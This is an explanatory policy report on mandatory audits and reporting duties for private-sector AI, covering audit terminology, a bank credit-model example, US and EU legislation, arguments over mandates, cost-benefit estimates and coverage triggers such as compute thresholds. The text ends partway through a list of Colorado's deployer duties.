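# Mandatory Audits and Reporting for Private-Sector AI, and How to Build a Domestic Industry to Carry Them Out

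## What an AI audit is and who takes part in it

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, against criteria set in advance. The auditor collects evidence, compares it with the criteria and reports a conclusion. The criteria can come from a law, a technical standard or a claim the company has published about itself. Audits are one part of AI assurance. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market survey by the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, uses that term for every means of measuring how trustworthy an AI system is and communicating the result to others.

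Some governments now require AI audits, and others are preparing to, but the vocabulary remains loose. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) in Washington, observed that people often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. *Going pro* (2025), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, described AI assurance work as fragmented and largely ad hoc. With such loose terms, a company can satisfy a vaguely worded duty to "audit" its system by running a few tests of its own, and the public may mistake the result for an independent assessment.

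### Developer and deployer

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software vendor to decide loan applications faster. The vendor is the developer because it chose the training data and trained and tested the model. The bank is the deployer because it enters applicants' details, sets the score below which it refuses a loan, and decides whether a loan officer may overrule the model. Laws tend to treat lending as a serious use of AI. California's government code lists credit, along with housing, employment and health care, among the decisions that make an automated system "high-risk", according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

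The vendor and the bank each hold part of the evidence. The vendor has the training data and the test results but may never see the bank's applicants. The bank knows who applied and who repaid, but it usually cannot inspect the model. If the bank refuses one group far more often than another, the cause could be the vendor's data, the bank's cut-off score, or a mismatch between the people in the training data and the bank's applicants. An auditor with access to only one of the companies may be unable to tell which. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that an audit of a company building on someone else's model is fully credible only if that model has also been audited. The paper is about the most capable general-purpose models, but the same reasoning applies to a credit model bought from a vendor.

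One company can hold both roles, as a bank does when it trains its own model. Brundage and colleagues count as a developer any firm that significantly extends what a frontier model can do, for instance by training it further. If a credit law adopted a similar test, a bank that retrained the vendor's model on its own loan book might also count as a developer.

### The three parties, and what passes between them

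Accountants have long had a general scheme for this kind of work, and it fits AI with little change. The international standard for assurance outside historical financial accounts, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2022), names a responsible party, a practitioner and the intended users. In the example, the bank is responsible for the lending system, an audit firm is the practitioner, and the users are those who will rely on the audit report, such as a regulator, investors, or another bank thinking of buying the same model. The standard calls whoever hires the auditor the engaging party, which may be the bank but does not have to be.

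ICAEW's *The five elements*, a guide from the accountants' institute for England and Wales, states that an assurance engagement must have a reader other than the party being audited. That reader can be inside the same organisation, as when a board wants a check on its own managers. Audits required by law are usually meant for outside readers. When a bank's lending AI is audited, rejected loan applicants perhaps have the most at stake, but they may never see the report unless the law makes the bank publish it.

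Four things then have to be in place.

The *subject* is what the auditor examines, such as the bank's decisions on personal loans during one year. ICAEW asks that a subject be identifiable and consistently measurable, which rules out a question like "is the bank's AI ethical?"

The *criteria* are the standards the auditor judges against. One criterion might be that no group's approval rate may fall below 80% of the rate for the group approved most often. ICAEW wants criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. This rule is easy to understand and two auditors would apply it the same way, but it may not be complete, since it leaves out the interest rates that successful applicants pay.

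The *evidence* might include the log of decisions, the applicants' records, interviews with staff and new runs of the model. ISAE 3000 distinguishes the quantity of evidence from its quality. A log of a million decisions is a large quantity, but it is nearly useless for this purpose if the bank never recorded which group each applicant belonged to.

The *conclusion* applies the criteria to the evidence. If the bank approved 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in another, the ratio is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75, which is below the 0.80 threshold. The auditor can state the conclusion more or less firmly depending on the level of assurance, meaning how thorough the work was. After thorough work, which accountants call reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion. After lighter work, called limited assurance, the auditor states only whether they found anything that suggests a material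 error.

### Whose audit is it?

Standards bodies classify audits by the auditor's relation to what is being audited. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for checking things against requirements, defines first-party work as work done by the organisation that provides the object being assessed or is itself that object. An example is a bank's risk team checking the bank's lending, and the work remains first-party if a consultant does it under the bank's control. Second-party work is done by someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a bank testing a vendor's model before signing a contract. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object. Where a system has both a developer and a deployer, a third-party auditor should be independent of both. A testing firm owned by the vendor would not qualify, even if it had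 no ties to the bank.

Writers on AI do not all follow this scheme, and they disagree most about how to classify hired firms and regulators. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reserves "third-party" for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire, including regulators, journalists and non-profits. It calls an independent firm paid by the company "external" instead. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses "third-party" both for a non-profit that Facebook engaged and for the US Food and Drug Administration reviewing a medical AI tool. ISO/IEC classes regulators that protect consumers as second-party because they represent users. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) also applies "second-party" to a different team within the same company.

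A statute that requires a "third-party audit" without further detail leaves open whether the company may choose and pay its auditor. The ISO/IEC definition allows this if the auditor is otherwise free of the company's control. Raji and colleagues conclude that the label matters less than the arrangements behind it, such as who selects and pays the auditor and what the auditor gets to see.

### Audits and their neighbours

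Several other activities look like audits and often feed into them.

| Activity | What happens | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Someone measures or describes a property of a system | The vendor's engineers measure how often the model predicts default correctly |
| Audit | An auditor judges evidence against stated criteria and reports a conclusion | An outside firm checks a year of loan decisions against a fair-lending rule |
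| Certification | A third party formally states that a product, process, organisation or person meets a standard | A certifier confirms that the bank's procedures for managing AI meet a published standard |
| Accreditation | An authoritative body recognises an auditor or certifier as competent and impartial | A national accreditation body approves the certifier |
| Government inspection | Public officials carry out the examination themselves | The banking supervisor sends its own examiners |

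Conformity assessment is the umbrella term for showing that something meets specified requirements, and all but the simplest evaluations can count as one. Many audits do not end in a certificate, and a certificate carries no legal guarantee by itself. ISO/IEC calls a company's statement of its own conformity a declaration. Recent American laws and bills have added the term independent verification organisation, or IVO. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a summary of a new California law, describes an IVO as a body that a state agency designates for its demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Government inspection differs from private auditing partly in how often it happens. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems from nursing homes to children's toys and found that public inspectors have limited capacity and tend to act on a complaint or a sign of risk instead of visiting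 everyone.

Evaluation and audit are the hardest terms to tell apart. Brundage and colleagues treat evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation running it, and verification as checking whether one specific claim is true. An audit can include both, but it also needs a qualified examiner, a systematic process and criteria to judge against. *Pragmatic auditing* describes a different distinction in ISO's standards for certifiers, which use "auditing" for processes and "evaluating" for products. But ISO/IEC's own vocabulary lists products among the things one can audit, so this distinction is a weak basis for a law.

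Research papers use the word "audit" even more loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits of AI components working together in larger systems, set three conditions for an audit: an independent auditor, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and an examination of system-level risks. Most of the audits it reviewed had no external auditor, their criteria varied widely, and over 66% were concepts or proposals. The review concluded that the work resembled evaluation more than formal auditing, and attributed this to the youth of the research field. Anyone drafting a mandate who borrows a method from this literature should check that it includes an external auditor.

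### Reporting and auditing are separate duties

A reporting duty requires a company to issue a statement about itself, while an audit duty requires it to let someone else test the evidence. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act imposes a reporting duty. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it requires large developers of the most capable models to write, follow and publish a framework describing how they handle certain safety matters. The framework tells readers what the developer says it does, but someone has to examine the developer's records to check whether it does so.

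Company reports still have value, because a company knows its own system better than any outsider. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the value of this inside access, but object that readers cannot tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld bad results. A company can also answer a narrower question than the one people care about. Raji and colleagues cite Clearview AI, a facial-recognition firm that advertised "100% accurate" results across all demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the legal and ethical dispute over where Clearview had got its photographs of faces.

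The two duties can apply together or separately. In an attestation engagement, as defined in ISAE 3000, the company measures itself and the auditor tests the result. If the bank had published an approval ratio of 0.82 and the auditor calculated 0.75, the auditor would report a misstatement. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring, and the bank need not have published anything. The standard excludes consulting, so a firm that helps the bank raise its ratio is not providing assurance, even if it issues a report.

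### How far the financial audit is a guide

The financial audit is the obvious comparison. *Financial Assurance* (2024), from the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, describes the American system, in which one private body writes the accounting standards, managers certify their company's figures and controls, and an independent accountant tests what they have certified. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation supervised by the US securities regulator, inspects the audit firms and can discipline them. NTIA judged this structure relatively effective but noted that it has critics. Much of it carries over to AI, above all the separation between those who make a claim, those who test it and those who write the rules.

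Financial auditing is also an imperfect model for AI audits because a company's accounts for last year stay fixed, while a vendor can update a bank's scoring model the week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every conclusion to state the assumptions it depends on and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

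Accountants also audit against generally accepted principles. For AI, CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds little agreement on which risks matter most or how they might arise, and notes that it is still notoriously hard to build tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know. Two competent auditors can therefore examine the same system and answer different questions.

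Financial auditors also use samples, but a ledger has a finite number of entries, so they could in principle check them all. An AI auditor could likewise check all of a bank's past loan decisions, but not how its model will treat next year's applicants. For a chatbot, past conversations are a tiny part of what could happen, because customers can type anything. The auditor therefore has to infer future behaviour from a set of tests, and the quality of that inference depends on which tests the auditor chooses.

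### How the idea reached law

Outsiders carried out the early audits of algorithms, mostly uninvited. The best known is Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial facial-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. According to Raji and colleagues, the US government's regular tests of facial recognition had failed to measure demographic differences before then. When the government did measure them, in 2019, it found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

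Legislators followed, at first with rules for particular uses and later with laws on the developers of the most capable models. The main enactments, some of them about audits and some about reporting or preparing the ground, are:

- **2021:** New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring tools
- **2022:** the European Union's Digital Services Act
- **2024:** the European Union's AI Act
- **2025:** California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act
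- **2026:** Virginia's HB 797; Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315); California's SB 813 and AB 1405

The source for the group of 2026 state laws is *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the American advocacy group Transparency Coalition. The Illinois governor signed that state's act in July, and California's governor signed both bills on 9 September, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Massachusetts may be next. Its Senate has passed a provision on independent evaluation, but the House version of the bill lacks it. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reported in early December that the two chambers were still negotiating and that the bill will die if they do not agree by 5 January 2027.

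## Deciding whether to require audits at all

New York City requires audits of AI hiring tools, and Illinois will soon require audits of the largest AI developers, but most companies that use AI can still decide for themselves whether to be audited. The bank that bought its credit model could hire an auditor if it saw a benefit. A legislator who wants to compel the bank therefore has to do more than show that audits are useful.

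The usual argument for a mandate has five premises:

1. People outside the company cannot observe how good an AI system is.
2. The harm from a bad system falls on people who did not choose it.
3. A company that judges its own system has a conflict of interest.
4. Too few companies would buy an outside audit voluntarily.
5. An audit can detect the harm at an acceptable cost.

All five have to hold for the same system, and for many systems at least one does not.

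### Where the premises hold and where they fail

A rejected loan applicant sees one decision and can't tell from it whether the model treats a group unfairly. That requires comparing thousands of decisions, which only the bank has. By contrast, someone using a tool that drafts emails sees most of its mistakes and can switch to another product. Outsiders can also test some systems without the company's help, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with commercial facial-analysis software.

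The case for requiring audits also depends on who bears the harm. A retailer that buys a poor stock-forecasting model loses its own money, so it has enough reason to check the model without being required to. A bank that wrongly refuses a good borrower loses some interest, but the borrower, who had no say in which model the bank bought, may lose a house. The state has less reason to step in when the people at risk chose the system and can easily leave it.

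The conflict of interest is real in most companies. A bank's risk team, for example, works for managers who want the model in use. CDT argues that outside assessment could reduce such conflicts and bring in a wider range of expertise. Internal assessments are still useful because they help companies find risks and give independent evaluators something to verify, according to commenters quoted in NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024). An outside firm also doesn't remove the conflict if the bank picks and pays it. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, the Federation of American Scientists complained in September 2026 that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies selected. The conflict of interest therefore supports independent auditing, but it lends little support to a mandate that lets a company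 choose a friendly auditor.

Voluntary demand for audits is not always weak. BSA's *Enhancing AI Accountability*, an article from the business software industry's trade association, points to cybersecurity, where many companies get independent audits although the law generally does not require them. Their customers ask for audit reports and security certificates, and some US states give legal protection to companies that comply with cybersecurity standards. This works because the customer bears the risk and can take its business elsewhere. A company buying a bank's services might ask for an AI audit in the same way, but a rejected loan applicant has no such leverage. Market incentives could also favour lax audits, if they have any effect at all, according to one commenter cited in NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024).

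Some companies have changed their view of voluntary action. OpenAI told NTIA that voluntary commitments should suffice at least for pre-deployment testing, content provenance, and trust and safety. By September 2026 it was backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). This change is some evidence against relying on pledges, though a company may also back a rule because it binds competitors.

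The last premise is the weakest. An auditor can check a loan model against a fair-lending rule because the use is narrow and the decisions leave records. A general-purpose chatbot is much harder to audit, partly because, as CDT notes, it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different settings. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California's lawmakers are struggling with the same problem.

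After an evaluator finds a fault, the company still has to act on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, traced what followed when outside evaluators reported problems in frontier models. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports and judged that 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

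Those figures probably overstate inaction, because a company can fix a fault without announcing it. They also concern frontier developers, so they are weak evidence about banks or employers. But they cast doubt on the assumption that companies will repair whatever outsiders find, and a mandate that requires an audit report but no follow-up relies on that assumption.

### What NTIA recommended in 2024, and why industry objected

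NTIA went through these arguments in a report of March 2024, after inviting public comment. Its central recommendation was that the government should require independent audits of high-risk AI systems that directly affect rights and safety. Alan Davidson, who then ran the agency, told reporters that "high risk" would look different from one sector to another, according to Axios. The report also called for:

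- "nutrition labels" describing a system's training data, limitations and appropriate uses
- a study of how liability rules could apply to AI harms
- money for bodies that support evaluation, including the federal AI Safety Institute
- registries of high-risk deployments, incidents and audits

NTIA is an advisory agency and could not impose any of this itself. It argued that required evaluations, "where warranted", would act as a check on false claims and risky AI and give companies a reason to evaluate their systems better. It acknowledged the objections, which several business groups had raised forcefully.

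BSA argued that policymakers should not mandate third-party audits until international, consensus-based standards exist to audit against. It was not a neutral party, since its members would be among the companies audited. But it had told NTIA that both developers and deployers should be required to carry out impact assessments, in which a company examines the likely effects of its own system. Its reasons for resisting outside audits deserve a proper answer.

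**Immature standards.** Without agreed criteria, a company cannot know in advance what it must do to pass. BSA could cite NTIA's own concession that the lack of consensus standards was a barrier to assurance and that internal evaluations were, for the time being, more mature than independent ones. For much the same reason, HRPA, a human-resources group, told NTIA that third-party audits should not be required in employment.

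Waiting to require audits also has a drawback, since people may not bother to write standards that nobody has to use. A government can instead prepare for audits before requiring them. California's two new laws provide for standards for verification bodies and a registry of evaluators. The governor also asked a group of experts to advise on whether to embed evaluators in frontier companies and whether to define an adequate audit, as Johnson described.

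**Competent auditors may be scarce and unsupervised.** BSA expected few auditors to understand complex AI systems at first, which would make audits slow. It also contrasted AI with finance, where a dedicated board supervises the auditors. A mandate passed before such supervision exists could give a great deal of authority to firms that nobody has vetted.

**Exposure of confidential material.** An audit may require a company to hand over trade secrets or customers' personal data. The bank, for instance, could have to give every applicant's financial records to an audit firm with weaker security than its own. One remedy proposed to NTIA was "structured transparency", in which the auditor queries the data but never receives all of it. For example, the auditor could learn the approval rate for each group without seeing any applicant's name.

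**Cost to small firms.** The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre told NTIA that an audit would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, said the cost comes from technical, legal and social expertise, data preparation and computing power. Another group replied that audits cost little compared with developing a system. That comparison may reassure developers, but it doesn't help a small lender that bought its model and has no development budget. A $150,000 audit would take 1.5% of annual revenue from a lender with revenue of $10 million, and 0.0015% from a bank with revenue of $10 billion.

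NTIA thought governments could manage these costs. Besides structured transparency, its commenters suggested a shared board to develop audit standards and avoid duplicate costs, free compliance help from government or industry associations, and audits that build on a company's internal controls. These measures would reduce costs, though a small firm would still pay more in proportion to its size.

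**Entrenchment of large companies.** Audit costs favor large companies, which can more easily afford them and can also shape the rules. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) notes that CDT has warned of capture and "regulatory moats", meaning rules that keep competitors out. According to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*, Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón found that EU policy gives large technology companies a growing role in implementing the rules meant to govern them. Exempting small firms eases the cost problem, but it leaves their customers unprotected and doesn't change who writes the standards.

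Perhaps the most serious objection is that audits can create **false credibility**, because it implies that a bad mandate could be worse than none. A bank that must produce an audit report but gains nothing from a thorough one will look for the cheapest firm likely to pass it. The report then reassures the regulator and makes a rejected applicant's complaint harder to believe. A paper by the consultancy Access Partnership and Workday, which sells HR software, warned that the quality of AI audits varies wildly and that companies may seek auditors with more favourable methods and scope. Workday has an obvious interest in avoiding audits, but critics of industry share the worry. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned in September 2026 that a poorly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. It gave the example of New York City's hiring law, which appears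 to cover too little to change employers' behaviour much. Auditor quality is also an issue in the White House's AI accord. Writing about the accord in *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells AI assurance, asked who audits the auditors.

### The alternatives

An audit mandate should also be compared with the other things a government could do.

*Liability* makes a company pay after it has caused harm. It needs no audit standard and costs a careful company little until something goes wrong. It works well when the victim knows about the harm and can trace its cause, as when a delivery robot hits a pedestrian. A rejected loan applicant usually can't do either. A company too small to pay large damages may also take risks that a richer one would avoid. An insurer that covers the damages might demand its own checks, which would lead to audits without a mandate.

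*Transparency alone* is cheap and quick. BSA mentions transparency reports, model cards and datasheets, which are published descriptions of a system or its data, and notes that regulators investigating a company can demand its impact assessment. Business buyers with technical staff can make good use of these documents, but a loan applicant probably cannot, and a regulator may have no reason to investigate a bank whose published figures look fine.

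*Government testing* prevents the company from choosing its examiner, and it makes most sense where inspectors already exist, as in banking. The difficulties are staffing and politics. When the White House was considering a plan to give security agencies first access to new frontier models, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that the plan would create a bottleneck and invite political capture. Government testing can also be opaque. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, July 2026) described complaints from technology companies and policy groups that the government disclosed little about its role in model releases.

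*Voluntary pledges* can start at once and change as the technology does. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models, and Elon Musk proposed that rival companies test one another's. But Rubio-Licht pointed out that such evaluations are symbolic if a company faces no consequence for failing or skipping them. Pledges also come mostly from a few famous developers, and few people would notice if an ordinary lender broke one.

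None of these alternatives fully replaces an audit where the harm is hidden and the victims have little leverage, but they can make an audit more useful. For example, an applicant could use a published audit report as evidence in a lawsuit, and a government could test a sample of systems to see whether private auditors had missed anything. Where a banking supervisor already examines lending models closely, a separate audit requirement might add costs with little benefit.

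### What has to surround an audit

CDT supports third-party assessment but does not think that testing is enough by itself. In September 2026 it published eight factors that it considers necessary for such assessment to be effective. Miranda Bogen, one of the three authors, also described several needs to Rubio-Licht, saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." Four of those needs translate readily to the bank:

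- **Measurement standards.** Every auditor would calculate approval ratios in the same way, so that a bank could not improve its result by changing firms.
- **A channel for reporting failures.** The auditor would tell the banking supervisor, or someone else outside the bank, about a failed check.
- **Mandatory repair.** The bank would have to correct the fault, or stop using the model.
- **Clear responsibilities.** The law would settle whether the bank or its vendor has to fix a fault in the model.

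Bogen worried that without clearly allocated responsibilities, the evaluations could end up "as a checkbox exercise." The Belfer findings suggest that mandatory repair deserves at least as much attention.

Evaluators have published their own conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about frontier developers. It calls for evaluators to keep editorial control, for no part of their pay to depend on what they find, and for companies to use several evaluation organisations with different expertise. It also calls for openness about methods, findings and the access evaluators had. These conditions protect the integrity of the findings, while Bogen's mostly concern what happens to them afterwards.

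Another limitation of most of the industry's proposals is that they mainly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties, according to the CDT paper that Broadband Breakfast summarised. A legislator worried about lending or hiring could adopt such a proposal in full without helping people who are turned down for loans or jobs.

### When an audit is worth its cost

An audit pays for itself when the harm it prevents is worth more than the audit costs. The value of the prevented harm can be estimated as the size of the harm multiplied by how much the audit lowers its yearly probability. The dollar amounts and probabilities below are invented, except for one percentage taken from another source.

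Suppose an audit costs $150,000 a year in total, and a faulty lending model would do $10 million of harm. The audit breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of that harm by 1.5 percentage points, because 1.5% of $10 million is $150,000. If the model could do only $200,000 of harm, the same audit would have to cut the chance by 75 points, and very few systems have a 75% chance of failing in a year to begin with.

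The same calculation shows why a bank might refuse an audit that would benefit society. Suppose the bank would bear only $1 million of the $10 million, through fines and lost customers, and applicants would bear the rest. An audit that cut the risk by 3 percentage points would then be worth $300,000 in total but only $30,000 to the bank, so the bank would sensibly decline to spend $150,000 on it. A mandate makes economic sense when, as here, an audit is worth more than it costs but the company paying for it gets too little of the benefit to buy it voluntarily.

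A cut of 3 points is not guaranteed, but it might result if the model had a 10% chance of causing the harm each year, the auditor found the fault 60% of the time and the bank then repaired it half the time (10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3). If the bank repaired it only 14% of the time, the share of significant findings for which the Belfer Center study found a documented company response, the cut would fall to 0.84 points, worth $84,000, and the audit would cost more than it saved. The true rate of repair may well be higher, and a bank that expects an audit may fix faults before the auditor arrives. Even so, requiring repairs could affect the result more than making the audit more thorough.

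Cheaper checks change the sum for smaller risks:

| Harm at stake | Cut needed to justify a $150,000 audit | Cut needed to justify a $5,000 internal check |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.5 points | 0.05 points |
| $1 million | 15 points | 0.5 points |
| $200,000 | 75 points | 2.5 points |

A $5,000 check will find less than a full audit, and the company doing it still has a conflict of interest. But it could be a sensible way to decide which systems need a full audit. IBM proposed something similar in comments to NTIA. Every organisation deploying AI would first make a high-level assessment of the system's potential for harm, and only systems that could do a lot of harm would go on to an outside audit.

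The calculation leaves out the damage a misleading audit could do and harms that are hard to value in money, such as the loss of a fair hearing. Legislators will also rarely know the probabilities. Still, the range in the table is so wide that rough estimates are often enough to distinguish a lending model from a tool that sorts the bank's internal mail.

This argument favors selective duties over a general one. NTIA took a similar position, writing that independent evaluations may be necessary for the riskiest systems. Illinois has also chosen a selective duty. From January 2028, its law will require independent compliance audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Revenue is easy to measure and a good guide to who can afford an audit, but it is a poorer guide to harm, especially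 among deployers. A small lender with a biased model can hurt more people than a large company that uses AI only to forecast its inventory.

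## Choosing which companies and systems are covered

A trigger is the condition that brings a company or system under a legal duty. It can be the company's revenue, the system's purpose, the number of people it affects, the computing power used to train it, its test results, or whether it has already caused harm. Any of these triggers will miss some systems that cause harm and cover some that don't.

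### What each trigger gets wrong

Most laws aimed at deployers define coverage by **use**, because the same software can be harmless in one setting and do serious harm in another. A model that ranks documents can sort a bank's internal mail or its job applicants. A company can easily check itself against a list of uses, but the list is never complete. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, accounts for this by letting companies process sensitive personal data to look for bias in systems outside the EU's high-risk category. Its example is scoring tools for public permits and licences, which can wrongly exclude people from public services. A list of uses also ignores scale, so it treats a bakery that screens 20 applicants a year the same as a retailer that screens two million.

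Counting the **people affected** fixes that, and it also helps show whether a system has enough cases for a statistical audit. Suppose a lender approves 60% of one group and 45% of another. With 40 applicants in each group, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so it may be due to chance and an audit would settle little. With 1,000 in each group, the gap is nearly 7 standard errors, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. But a headcount doesn't measure how serious the effects are. A chatbot that tells 200,000 customers when the branch opens matters less than a hospital tool that ranks 300 patients for intensive care.

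**Revenue** shows who can afford an audit, and some laws also count the people whose data a business handles. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California's new rules on automated decisions apply only to businesses that the state's privacy act already covers, so many systems may fall outside them. The act covers a business if its revenue is above roughly $26 million or if it handles the data of 100,000 residents or households. A tenant-screening firm with a dozen staff could qualify on the second test.

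**Measured capability** looks like the most direct trigger for frontier models, but someone has to run the tests before anyone knows whether the law requires them. The choice of measure is also unsettled. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), but pointed out that loss does not depend on the later stage of training, in which a model learns to do things like write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore have quite different abilities. For deployers, a capability trigger can miss the more harmful systems, since a credit model that predicts badly may do more harm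 than one that predicts well.

A **past incident** is good evidence that a system can fail, but an audit triggered by one comes too late for the first victims. Rejected loan applicants, for example, seldom learn that an incident has occurred. Requiring an audit whenever a company reports an incident also gives the company a reason not to report. Incidents are better used to move a company to a stricter duty, provided complaints and regulators' findings count alongside the company's own reports.

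### Why compute thresholds age

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and several other American laws and bills set their threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, and the measure made sense while each generation of models was much larger than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how that pattern ended. Earlier GPT releases were each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining to continue that pattern, but OpenAI did not pretrain it at that scale.

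Anthropic's models are another example. In March 2025 the company told Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger, according to Mollick's account, which the software developer Willison (2025) quoted on a blog. By December 2026 most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had still used less than 10^26 operations, according to remarks by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that this figure includes the later stages of training. That makes it comparable with California's threshold, which counts later training too. However, a commenter replied to that post that Anthropic's largest models may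 well have crossed the threshold.

If the duty applies to each model above the threshold, it misses most of Anthropic's 2026 releases. It could instead apply to companies, in which case training one model above the threshold is enough for a company to be covered.

A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. If the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 ÷ *g*^t after *t* years. With an illustrative *g* of 3, the requirement drops to about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, one twenty-seventh of the original amount. A threshold of 10^26 could then miss models with that capability. Chips also get cheaper, so more companies can afford to cross 10^26 with models that are no longer remarkable, and the threshold would cover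 those too.

An agency could revise the compute threshold every year, but it would need the developers' own records. In the same remarks reported by 机器之心, McCandlish said that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. A compute threshold is also nearly useless for covering deployers, because a bank can train an ordinary credit-scoring model on an office server, using far less compute than any threshold meant for frontier models.

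### The European list and the way out of it

The EU's AI Act starts with how a system is used. Its Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area it lists specific uses, such as screening job applicants and scoring people's creditworthiness. The Act separately covers AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices.

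A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm. To qualify, it must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result
- carry out a preparatory task

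Software that converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify for the exemption, but software that ranks the candidates would not, because the exemption excludes any system that profiles people by automatically evaluating their personal characteristics.

The developer, which EU law calls the provider, makes this judgement itself. It must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market, and national authorities can ask to see it. It must also register the exempted system in the EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the requirement, which is a useful safeguard because the regulator would not otherwise know which companies had exempted themselves.

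High-risk systems do not usually need an outside audit under the EU AI Act. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve independent conformity assessment bodies. Developers of credit models check their own compliance with the Act, so the EU list is not a precedent for mandatory third-party audits of lenders.

The Omnibus, in force since 27 July, also delayed those requirements. It moved the date for the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to **2 December 2027**, and the date for AI in regulated products is now **2 August 2028**. The European Union said this was because technical standards and national authorities were not ready and keeping the old date would have raised costs. This gives some support to BSA's warning against imposing duties before standards exist.

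The delay also gives developers a way to avoid the duties. If one unit of a system is lawfully on the market before the duties begin, the developer can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. A vendor of credit-scoring software therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and to put off redesigning its product afterwards, even when a redesign would make it fairer.

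### Colorado's law after the rewrite

Colorado also regulates by use, but its law now requires much less than the version it replaced. A 2024 act would have required deployers to take steps against algorithmic discrimination from 30 June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reported that the attorney general had promised not to enforce the act while a replacement was pending. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May, so the 2024 act never came into operation. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

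The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. It sets no minimum company size. It does exempt some companies that answer to other rules, including most health-care providers and, in their insurance business, insurers already subject to the state's own rules on algorithms. A deployer has four main duties:

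- **Before the decision,** it must tell people that it uses such a system. A prominent public notice is enough.
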